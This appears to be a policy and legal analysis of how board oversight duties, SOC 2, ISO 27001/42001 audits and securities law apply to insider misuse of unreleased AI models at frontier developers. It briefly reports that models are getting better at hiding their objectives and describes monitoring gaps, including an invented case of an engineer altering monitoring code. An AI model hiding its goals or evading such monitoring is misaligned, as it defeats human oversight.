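The directors oversaw cybersecurity poorly. Two committees were responsible for it, but neither reported to the full board about it in the 26 months before the attack. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned a follow-up that never took place. Until November 2019 the company used the password "solarwinds123", which an outsider discovered.

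Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the case in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). The committees existed and functioned, and nobody had told them about the password. Their silence looked careless, but it did not amount to bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

The larger obstacle was that SolarWinds had not broken any law. Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, the danger that a company will violate positive law, from business risk, which covers decisions such as how much to spend on keeping criminals out. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over business risk. Glasscock knew of no case in which a Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine liability in an extreme case. He gave little weight to federal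 guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks or to the stock exchange's guide for directors, because neither set binding rules for cybersecurity itself.

In SolarWinds, Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to the board, since the company was a victim. A developer is also a victim when an employee steals its research secrets. But if an employee uses the developer's model to attack someone else, the developer itself may have broken the law, as Caremark and AmSouth did through their employees.

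### Do the frontier AI laws give boards something to enforce?

The new state laws weaken the business-risk defence. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Directors who never ask whether their company follows its framework would be failing to oversee compliance with a legal duty. Advice published on JD Supra similarly warns directors of companies with binding cybersecurity rules to make sure the company complies.

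California's law affects usage records less directly, because it does not specifically require developers to log every staff session. That obligation would usually come from the company's own framework. If a company promised in its framework that analysts would review all use of helpful-only models and they didn't, the company would probably have broken the statute. Unfortunately, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

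The violation also has to be serious. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that directors are liable only for ignoring legal violations "so obvious and material" that doing so amounts to bad faith. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A shareholder would have a much better case if the same lapse led to a criminal charge or the loss of major customers.

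The White House Accord adds little to this duty, because it is voluntary and a court would probably treat it like the guidance in the SolarWinds case. But a board committee that receives the promised reports will find it harder to claim that it knew nothing.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). They point out that companies struggle to monitor systems whose decisions nobody can explain. That difficulty should matter less for insider misuse, because a usage record shows what the employee asked for even if nobody can explain the model's answer.

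According to the article on corporate oversight at CLS Blue Sky Blog, public companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies, so the board's reporting system may itself depend on a model. Directors would then need to know what the model filters out, since it can drop real incidents, as Anthropic's filter did.

Even outside AI, few oversight claims produce a verdict. In July 2025, Meta shareholders went to trial seeking $8 billion over the company's handling of user privacy. It was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial, according to Yehonatan Shiman in an article listed on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. The parties settled on the second day, so the court never ruled on what the directors should have done.

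### One case of misuse under both branches

Suppose a research engineer spends four months using a helpful-only model to break into a competitor's network. Monitoring software raises 11 alerts, and analysts confirm six of them. The head of security keeps quiet because the engineer is close to finishing an important project. The board learns of it when the competitor sues and California's attorney general alleges that the company ignored the review process in its framework. (The case is invented.)

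The outcome for the directors would depend mostly on what they had set up beforehand and what they knew.

| What the board had done | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No committee covered internal use, and directors never discussed it | Blue Bell | The claim has a fair chance of surviving |
| A committee covered it and received general security reports, but none mentioned the alerts | AmSouth and SolarWinds | Dismissal |
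| The committee learned of the six confirmed alerts and the breach of the framework, and did nothing | The red-flags branch of *Stone v. Ritter* | The claim has its best chance |
| The committee learned of them and ordered an investigation that moved too slowly | Boeing in 2026 | Dismissal |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a large developer. It is discouraging because the directors would still win even though nobody passed the alerts on to the committee. Directors therefore have a legal reason to create a channel for reports, but only a weak one to test whether bad news gets through it.

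The head of security is easier to hold liable because they knew about the alerts and deliberately did not report them. But the claim belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it. They may prefer to dismiss the person quietly and avoid a public lawsuit.

If the chief executive had broken into the network or ordered the break-in, shareholders could accuse the chief executive of disloyalty without relying on a failure of oversight. The other directors' liability would still depend on what they knew.

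### Who can sue, and what records they can see

An oversight claim is normally a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must generally have owned shares at the time of the wrong. Members of the public harmed by the misuse cannot bring this claim, nor can employees who hold only unexercised options.

The shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. To show futility in the usual oversight case, the shareholder must give specific facts showing that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Both the SolarWinds and second Boeing cases ended at this step. Founder control could help the shareholder, because directors who are too close to a founder can't fairly decide whether to sue that founder.

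Shareholders usually get these facts by inspecting company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Before 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over executives' emails. Delaware's amendments of March 2025 limited inspection mainly to formal documents such as:

- minutes of board and committee meetings;
- materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions;
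- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- questionnaires about directors' independence.

The shareholder must have a proper purpose, must describe that purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and can see only records specifically related to the purpose. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce something equivalent. To get any other records, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary and essential.

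In the invented case, the shareholder would almost certainly not see the usage records, because they never reached the board. But two years of board minutes with no mention of internal use would support a claim like the one against Blue Bell. Proving that the head of security suppressed the alerts would be much harder, because the evidence would probably be in emails and case files, which a whistleblower or a government investigation might have to supply.

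Companies also make mistakes when they produce records. SolarWinds left out minutes that would have helped its directors. The minutes suggested that the audit committee had discussed cybersecurity in April 2020, but the company handed them over only after the shareholders had filed their complaint.

### Public benefit companies, Nevada and Texas

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated purpose includes "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

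Directors of such a company can more easily justify expensive monitoring that reduces profit. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance properly does not count as bad faith when a court decides whether directors owe damages. The status therefore does not make directors much more likely to owe damages for ignoring misuse.

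Nevada and Texas protect directors more than Delaware does. Nevada automatically limits directors' and officers' liability for damages to cases of intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Shareholders there generally need 15% of the shares to inspect a company's financial records, and that right does not apply to public companies that file their federal reports.

In May 2025, Texas gave its listed companies protection similar to Nevada's. They can also require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Texas also excludes most emails and text messages from the records that shareholders can inspect.

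Delaware's bad-faith test is already so hard to meet that the formal difference in liability is fairly small. The limits on who can sue and what they can read probably matter more, because they would stop most shareholders before they could argue bad faith.

### Which directors would receive the reports

The table shows the main board bodies and who ultimately controls the votes.

| Developer | State law | Board body | Voting control |
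|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Delaware | The board, some of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | Founders, through a special class of share |
| Google | Delaware | Committees of the parent company, Alphabet, on audit, risk and compliance | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes |
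| Meta | Delaware | Audit and risk oversight committee | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority |
| xAI | Texas, through its parent company, SpaceX | SpaceX's board | Elon Musk holds a majority |

OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair, Zico Kolter, did not get a seat on the company's board in the October 2025 restructuring. The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and can require safeguards or stop a release. That remit is broad enough to include internal use. But stopping a release would not stop an employee from misusing an unreleased model, so the committee would need a different power, such as cutting off that employee's access.

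Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 gives the founders more power than Inter Capital's earlier description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust suggested. Before the filing became public, Inter Capital described the Trust as an independent body of five people with special shares and a growing right to elect directors, eventually a majority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through their Class F share, and that together with employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes control only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

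The Trust would therefore be a weak check on a founder who misused a model. It could still question the directors it elects. A founder who overruled the Trust to stop an investigation would also need support from employees, and some of them would probably ask why.

In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a risk and compliance committee, and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, to settle a shareholder suit about antitrust violations. Like Boeing's safety committee, the committee suggests that shareholder suits can change what boards hear even when no court finds the directors liable.

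None of these remits provides for a regular report to directors on how staff use unreleased models, so having a committee is poor evidence that directors see usage records or even summaries of them. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can read the alert figures their companies have published, but those figures mostly concern the behaviour of models. A director who wanted to know about misuse by staff would have to ask the security team for its confirmed cases and its list of exempt accounts.

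## What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and financial-audit reports say about staff access

If a director asks whether staff use of AI models is recorded, the security team may point to outside examiners who already check staff access. AI developers get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates mainly because business customers ask for them, and financial auditors test who can get into the systems behind a company's accounts. These examinations are good at finding people who shouldn't have an account, but they rarely cover what someone with a legitimate account asks a model to do.

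| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | IT general controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body | International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with a sister body | PCAOB, for audits of US public companies |
| Who examines | Licensed accounting firm | Certification body | The company's financial auditor |
| Main evidence | Samples from a period of months | Documents, interviews and samples | Samples from systems that feed the accounts |
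| What an outsider receives | Long report, usually confidential | Short certificate | Opinion in the annual report |
| Cost of failing | Lost customers | No certificate, or a suspended one | More audit work and, for serious failures at public companies, disclosure to investors |

### How a SOC 2 examination works

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is an attestation, a signed opinion by an outside auditor on whether stated controls exist or operate as described. The company's managers first write a description of the system, covering its services, infrastructure and the controls that protect it. The auditor then tests those controls. Managers therefore decide where the system begins and ends, which affects whether the report covers internal use of models.

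In a SOC 2 audit, the company designs its own controls and the auditor judges whether they meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. There are 61 criteria, according to Fitzgerald's *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), and the 33 on security apply to every report. Group CC6 covers access. Under the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company must authorize people before giving them credentials and remove the credentials when the authorization ends. The accompanying guidance suggests periodic reviews to find people who have access they don't need. Group CC7 covers operations, including monitoring systems for anomalies and responding to security incidents.

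In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type 2 is much more useful because almost any company can correct its user lists for a single date.

A Type 2 report lists every test and its result. If a control failed in a tested case, the auditor records an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions if other controls made up for them, so someone who reads only the opinion can miss these exceptions. The auditor qualifies the opinion when the failures mean that the company missed one of the criteria. A qualified opinion brings no fine, but it can lose the company sales. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that some organizations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with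 a supplier.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate covers

ISO 27001:2022 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and regular reviews a company uses to protect its information. A certification body checks the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the system. Bureau Veritas (2026) recertified IBM's cloud infrastructure business in August. The certificate is valid until October 2029, provided the management system keeps working satisfactorily.

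Annex A of ISO 27001 lists 93 controls. The company records which of them it uses, and justifies leaving out the rest, in a statement of applicability. Control 5.18 requires a company to grant, review, change and remove access rights under its own rules. Control 8.15 requires it to produce, store, protect and analyse logs, and control 8.16 requires it to monitor its systems for anomalous behaviour.

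The logging control requires companies to analyse logs as well as store them, but each company decides which events to log based on its own risk assessment. A developer could therefore log sign-ins and permission changes, analyse those carefully and leave out the text of prompts.

Outsiders normally see a company's ISO 27001 certificate but not the auditor's findings. The company must fix any serious failure the auditor finds, called a major nonconformity, before it can get or renew the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, a plan to correct it is usually enough.

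### What financial auditors test

Financial auditors care about access for a narrower reason. Anyone who can alter the database used to calculate a company's revenue can alter its accounts. Auditors therefore test IT general controls, which are the controls over system access, changes and operations that a financial audit relies on.

Financial auditors don't always test controls on staff access themselves. Many companies rent their accounting software from a supplier, and KPMG reports that auditors then often rely on the supplier's SOC 1 report, which covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting.

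An auditor who finds a failed control has to judge how badly it could distort the accounts. The most serious grade is a material weakness, a reasonable possibility that a large error would go undetected. A public company has to disclose any material weakness, and investors tend to notice. Only some AI developers need a separate audit opinion on these controls.

Financial auditors have good reason to test a developer's records of customer use, because the company bills customers for the amount of text its models process. It doesn't bill staff for their use, and an auditor can check the cost of the computing power involved from invoices and equipment records, without knowing what anyone asked.

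### One quarterly access review, seen by three examiners

Suppose a developer reviews access to its billing database every quarter. The database holds customer information and produces invoices, so the SOC 2, ISO 27001 and financial auditors would all be interested in it.

On 1 April an administrator exports a list of 240 accounts, some of which are service accounts, used by software. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the current SOC 2 guidance encourages companies to consider contractors' and service accounts along with employees', so the review should include them. Managers have until 15 April to approve or reject each account. They approve 228 and reject 12, one of which belongs to an engineer who left on 20 March. Company policy gives the IT department one day to disable a leaver's account, but it disabled this one on 9 April, 20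 days after the engineer left.

A SOC 2 auditor preparing a Type 2 report on the whole year might examine two of the four reviews. For each, the auditor would check that the exported list was complete, that every manager had signed off and that the rejected accounts had been removed. The auditor would also sample employees who left, say 25 of the year's 80, from the personnel department's records, because IT's list of closed accounts would omit anyone whose account IT forgot to close.

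If the auditor picks the April review, the late removal should be obvious. If the auditor picks a different review, the sample of leavers still has a 31% chance of including the engineer. The auditor would find the problem about two-thirds of the time and would list it in the report as an exception.

An ISO 27001 auditor would probably take a smaller sample and ask more about causes. The auditor might ask the database's owner to walk through the latest review, and might then check whether a few former staff lost access within the time the company's policy allows. If the removal was late because the personnel department had sent its notice to an abandoned mailbox, the auditor would want to see the company fix that. One late removal would probably count as a minor nonconformity.

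The financial auditor might look at the same two reviews, but would then ask whether the engineer's account could change invoices and whether anyone had used it after 20 March. If nobody had, the failure would probably be minor. Of the three examinations, only this one leads naturally to checking how the account was used, and the auditor would stop once satisfied that the financial statements were right.

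SOC 2, ISO 27001 and financial auditors can all confirm that managers signed off on staff access, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the managers thought about each account. A manager who approves 60 accounts in 40 seconds may leave the same signature as one who called each team leader first. If the system keeps timestamps, an auditor could check how long the approvals took.

The same review would be almost useless for checking the engineer in the invented log entry, because a quarterly snapshot misses any permission that starts and ends between two reviews. The engineer's permission to use a helpful-only model ran for 14 days from 3 March, so it would have expired before an administrator exported the list on 1 April.

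### Which systems the developers' certificates cover

Among the leading developers, OpenAI publishes unusually clear information about audit scope. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products in scope for outside audits, including several versions of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and the API platform, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, starting the day after the previous report's period ended, so there is no untested gap.

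Neither page mentions research clusters, unreleased models or helpful-only versions. Codex is the listed product most relevant to staff use, since OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of coding agents. But the list covers Codex as a product for customers, and doesn't show whether auditors looked at how OpenAI's employees use it.

Anthropic lists a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate on a help page about its commercial products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise and Anthropic's API in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is normally the machines that serve customers, not the ones researchers experiment on. The Texas document also mentions audit logging, but as a feature that lets customers' administrators track their own staff.

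Google also organizes its public compliance pages by product, mainly Google Cloud and Workspace, so the pages are a poor guide to what happens on research machines at Google DeepMind.

The full SOC 2 reports may cover more than these summaries, but only customers with an account can read OpenAI's. Research and product systems may also share controls. If all staff use one sign-in system, an auditor who tests how quickly departing staff lose access is partly testing access to research machines. So although the public documents give no evidence that examiners covered internal models, they may have done so.

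The narrow scope makes commercial sense. A bank that buys ChatGPT wants to know whether OpenAI will protect the bank's data, and has little reason to pay for an examination of a research cluster that never handles that data.

### How a clean report can coexist with unread prompt logs

If a developer did include its research cluster, its managers could truthfully write that staff need approval to use unreleased models, that managers review the approvals every quarter, and that analysts investigate suspicious sign-ins. The company might also store all prompts without anyone reading them. An auditor could still test all the listed controls, find no exceptions and correctly issue a clean opinion.

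The company could close this gap by adding a control to the description, for example a promise that an analyst will compare every helpful-only session with the purpose stated in its permission within one working day. The auditor would then sample sessions and report any that lacked the comparison. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) already allow this, because they can apply to a whole company or a single division. A board or a large customer could ask for this control, and would learn much more from it than from a general statement that the company is "SOC 2 compliant".

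The AICPA is rewriting the SOC 2 criteria, but its proposal wouldn't by itself ensure that staff use of frontier models is recorded. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds guidance on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and training data. Fitzgerald cites a count that found AI language in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria. One example covers staff use of unapproved AI tools, but insider misuse at an AI developer is more likely to involve a tool that the developer built and approved.

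The details of the new guidance would also be optional, as they are in the current guidance. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the AICPA proposes to apply the final criteria to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also proposing changes to the rules for management's description. Those rules could require management to disclose whether internal models are inside or outside the system, which would probably help readers more than another general reference to AI.

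### What ISO 42001 adds

ISO 42001 applies the management-system approach to AI. A certified company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and assign responsibility for them. One control in its annex requires the company to log events while an AI system is in use and to decide when else to log them. Another requires it to make sure that people use AI systems as intended. Together, these controls come closer to addressing insider misuse than anything in SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

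An event log could satisfy the logging control by recording times and error codes without prompts, and the control doesn't require anyone to read the log. As with ISO 27001, a company can leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO 42001 certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included Anthropic's certificate since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its certificate covers AI models and products, for both consumers and businesses, and applies to OpenAI as both a producer and a provider of AI.

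The word "models" makes this scope broader than a list of products, so it might include an unreleased model. But OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the role of AI user, which a company takes on when its staff use a model for their own work. An auditor could reasonably spend the whole visit on how OpenAI builds and supplies models without asking how its employees use them.

### How far readers can trust the examiners

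Companies choose and pay their examiners in all three cases, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. But auditors risk a lawsuit or the loss of their licence if they are too lenient.

The checks on financial auditors are stronger. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit US public companies, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that its review of 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audits without enough evidence. Some firms outside that system still have problems with access controls. Maner Costerisan's *AICPA Peer Review Updates* lists failure to document an understanding of IT controls among the problems reviewers have found in financial audits.

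SOC 2 auditors mostly answer to other accountants. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its program have a peer review every three years, so a careless firm could issue many reports between reviews.

The AICPA is worried about firms that do SOC 2 examinations quickly and in bulk, often with software from another company. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warns of examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The AICPA says such examinations don't meet professional standards. It told peer reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they may need to compare several, often about five, where the risk looks high. Its staff planned to start contacting the leaders of these peer reviews early from June 2026.

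Auditors who depend on software vendors for clients face a further conflict of interest, because they may find it hard to tell one of those clients that its controls failed. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants against arrangements that limit their power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report problems.

The best-known accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sold software for obtaining these reports and certificates. In March 2026 the anonymous writer deepdelver accused the company, in *Delve* (2026), of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without proper review. The accusations covered SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the accusations and attributed similarities between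 reports to standard industry templates.

These allegations come from someone whose identity and motives are unknown, and none of these accounts cites a finding by a court or regulator. Auditors reuse a lot of text, so templates could explain identical wording, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results at companies with different systems, or for evidence of meetings that never happened.

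Inc. names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x as clients that announced they were leaving Delve. None is a frontier developer, so the case is weak evidence about the reports that OpenAI or Anthropic buy. To check their own company's auditor, a director can look up the firm's peer review status in an AICPA database, as Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises. The director should also ask for the full report and read management's description first, because even a very careful auditor may have examined only the systems that customers use.

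## Which internal-control laws apply to which AI developers

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its financial auditor will therefore soon have to give a formal opinion on its internal controls. OpenAI is still private, so its auditor has no such duty. But the internal-control laws for public companies protect investors from false accounts, and they cover staff use of AI models only in a few special cases.

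### What changes when a company goes public

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom disclosed its false accounting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both this act and the older Securities Exchange Act.

| Rule | What a listed company must do | Delays and exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 302 | The chief executive and finance chief certify each periodic report, and tell the auditor and audit committee about serious control weaknesses | New companies can at first omit some wording about financial controls |
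| Section 404(a) | Managers assess every year whether controls over financial reporting work | Starts with the second annual report |
| Section 404(b) | The outside auditor gives its own opinion on those controls | Same delay; smaller companies are exempt |
| Audit committee | Independent directors hire and oversee the auditor | New companies have a year to make every member independent |
| Exchange Act accounting rules | Keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls | None for new companies |
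| Form 8-K, item 1.05 | Disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material | The US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety |

Section 404(b) generally applies once investors outside the company hold shares worth at least $75 million and annual revenue reaches $100 million. If those shares are worth $700 million or more, it applies regardless of revenue. "Emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below $1.235 billion, can be exempt for up to five years after listing. The SEC has planned since 2025 to simplify these categories, but the frontier developers are far above all these thresholds.

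Anthropic ticked "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published on 26 October. That category is exempt from section 404(b), but every newly listed company starts in it, and Anthropic did not tick the box for emerging growth companies. If its financial year is the calendar year, the first assessment by managers and the first auditor's opinion will come with its annual report for 2027, due in early 2028.

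Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A controlled company needs an independent audit committee, but it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees on pay and nominations. Directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could be good members of the audit committee, since the founders' share has no vote on them, although the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

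Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require its listed companies to have internal auditors. Large Nasdaq companies usually have them anyway, because managers can hardly complete the section 404(a) assessment unless somebody tests the controls.

### The status of seven developers

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The dates for SpaceX and Anthropic assume that their financial years match the calendar year.

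| Developer | Legal form | Listing | Section 404 reports by managers and auditor | Other rules in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Delaware corporation | Public | Both, every year | Apply |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Public | Both, every year | Apply |
| Microsoft | Washington corporation | Public | Both, every year | Apply |
| Amazon | Delaware corporation | Public | Both, every year | Apply |
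| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas corporation | Public since June 2026 | Both, from early 2028 | Apply |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Public since November 2026 | Both, from early 2028 | Apply |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | Private | Neither | Don't apply |

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI and Google DeepMind are not listed separately, so their parent companies, SpaceX and Alphabet, have the legal duties. This makes the rules less effective, because auditors judge a weakness by its effect on the whole group's accounts, and a serious failure in a research lab might barely affect the accounts of a company that makes most of its money from advertising.

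OpenAI has taken a first step towards listing. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported the filing on 8 June. A confidential draft lets the SEC comment before investors see it, and brings none of the duties in the first table. Anthropic (2026) had announced its own confidential draft a week earlier. It published a prospectus almost five months later and started trading 24 days after that. OpenAI could therefore become subject to most of these rules within a month of publishing a prospectus.

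A company can also become subject to many of these laws without listing, because it must generally register its shares if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Employees who got their shares as pay don't count towards the shareholder limits, which helps large start-ups stay private.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

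Congress added the rule on accounting controls to the Exchange Act in 1977, in response to companies that had hidden bribes in their books. One part requires reasonable assurance that "access to assets is permitted only in accordance with management's general or specific authorization". On its own, that language sounds like a rule about who may use an unreleased model.

The SEC tried a similar reading against SolarWinds, the software company that Russian hackers used to reach its customers. In October 2023 it sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' source code, databases and products were among its most important assets, so weak passwords and loose access rights broke the rule.

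In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed that claim. He held that "accounting controls" are the controls a company uses to record and reconcile its transactions accurately, and that they do not include cybersecurity controls, however important those are. The SEC's reading would have let it regulate padlocks on storage sheds and background checks on night guards, since these protect assets too. Engelmayer also dismissed a claim that the company had inadequate procedures for reporting incidents to the people who decide on disclosure. The company had such procedures, and the fact that staff had misjudged two incidents did not show that the procedures were inadequate.

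Engelmayer allowed one important fraud claim to continue. SolarWinds had published a statement on its website describing strong password and access controls, and the SEC alleged that the company and Brown knew this was false. He allowed the claim even though SolarWinds had written the statement for customers.

The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges can disagree with it. A month before the ruling, the SEC had used the broader theory in a $2.125 million settlement with the printing company R.R. Donnelley over its response to a cyberattack. Two of the five commissioners objected. The SEC said that dropping the SolarWinds case did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases, but it seems unlikely to try the theory again soon.

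### Could model weights count as assets?

A lawyer could argue that Engelmayer's ruling leaves room for a narrower claim, because a model's weights are valuable in themselves, whereas passwords only protect other things. The weights are perhaps the most valuable thing a developer owns. On this argument, if someone uses them without management's authorization, the company has failed to control access to an asset.

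I doubt this would succeed.

The source code in the SolarWinds case was also valuable in itself, but that did not persuade Engelmayer. Weights also fit badly into the rest of the rule, which requires companies to compare their recorded assets with the assets they have. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an immediate expense, so most of a model's value never appears in the books. The chips that run the model do appear there, so they would be a better basis for the argument.

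The larger difficulty is that insiders usually have permission to use the model. In the invented log entry, the engineer's manager had approved access to the helpful-only model. The lawyer would have to argue that the approval covered only biology tests, so using the model to change monitoring code went beyond it. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument about a different statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken the federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use the database.

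The argument is weakest against a chief executive, who can authorize access on management's behalf. It is strongest against an employee who copies weights without permission, but trade secret law already covers such copying.

### Where the rules do reach model use

The accounting rules matter if someone falsifies the books to hide a session. The invented chief executive's unlogged job used 73,728 chip-hours, which would cost about $221,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. If finance staff charged it to a nonexistent project on the executive's orders, the company's books would be false. The rule on accurate books has no minimum amount, and the Exchange Act separately bans anyone from knowingly falsifying them. But if the staff honestly recorded the cost as general research computing, the books would be accurate and the misuse would remain hidden.

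Executives' private use of a company's AI models can also be a form of pay. Public companies must disclose personal benefits to their top executives, such as private trips on a company jet, once these total $10,000 in a year. An executive who used $221,000 of computing power to plan a political campaign would arguably have received such a benefit, but noticing the use and working out its purpose would require a usage record.

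The Form 8-K rule covers unauthorized events on a company's own systems that endanger those systems or the information on them, whether an insider or a hacker causes them. The engineer's change to the monitoring service might qualify, but the company would have to disclose it only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. One code change at a company worth $1.5 trillion is almost certainly not important enough, but the theft of its best unreleased model might well be. The rule probably wouldn't cover an engineer who used a model to break into a competitor's network, because the damage would be to someone else's systems. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the disclosure requirement, partly because early disclosure can help attackers.

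Public statements may matter most. After SolarWinds, a listed developer risks a fraud claim if it knowingly exaggerates how well it monitors its staff and the exaggeration would matter to investors. A claim is even easier for buyers of newly issued shares, who can sue the company over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them.

Anthropic's prospectus discusses internal use mainly as a source of risk from the models themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned it could lose visibility into its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research. It said misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine that research, introduce vulnerabilities or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic also told investors that it may become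 worse at measuring how aligned its models are, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives.

The examples of human misuse that Nolan quotes are malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, which could come from anyone with access. They don't cover the particular danger of an employee with a helpful-only model. Such a warning also gives investors no right to see a log. It mostly protects the company, which can later say it disclosed the risk. But a company may be misleading investors if it describes a problem as merely possible when it has already happened.

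### What binds a private developer

OpenAI has no public shareholders, but the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales, so OpenAI can't lie to investors about its controls when it raises money. Large investors in private companies also usually negotiate rights to see financial statements and budgets and to inspect some records. Standard agreements let the company withhold trade secrets, which would include most prompts sent to an unreleased model. The investors' rights normally end when the company goes public, so a large investor may then be entitled to less information.

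Lenders typically ask for accounts, notice of events that threaten repayment, and the right to inspect the borrower's books. A lender that takes chips as security wants to know where they are and whether they still work, but has little interest in what staff ask the models running on them. Customers negotiate terms to protect their own data. A large customer or lender could demand proof that someone reviews all use of helpful-only models, and cancel the contract if the developer didn't provide it, but so far they have had little commercial reason to do so.

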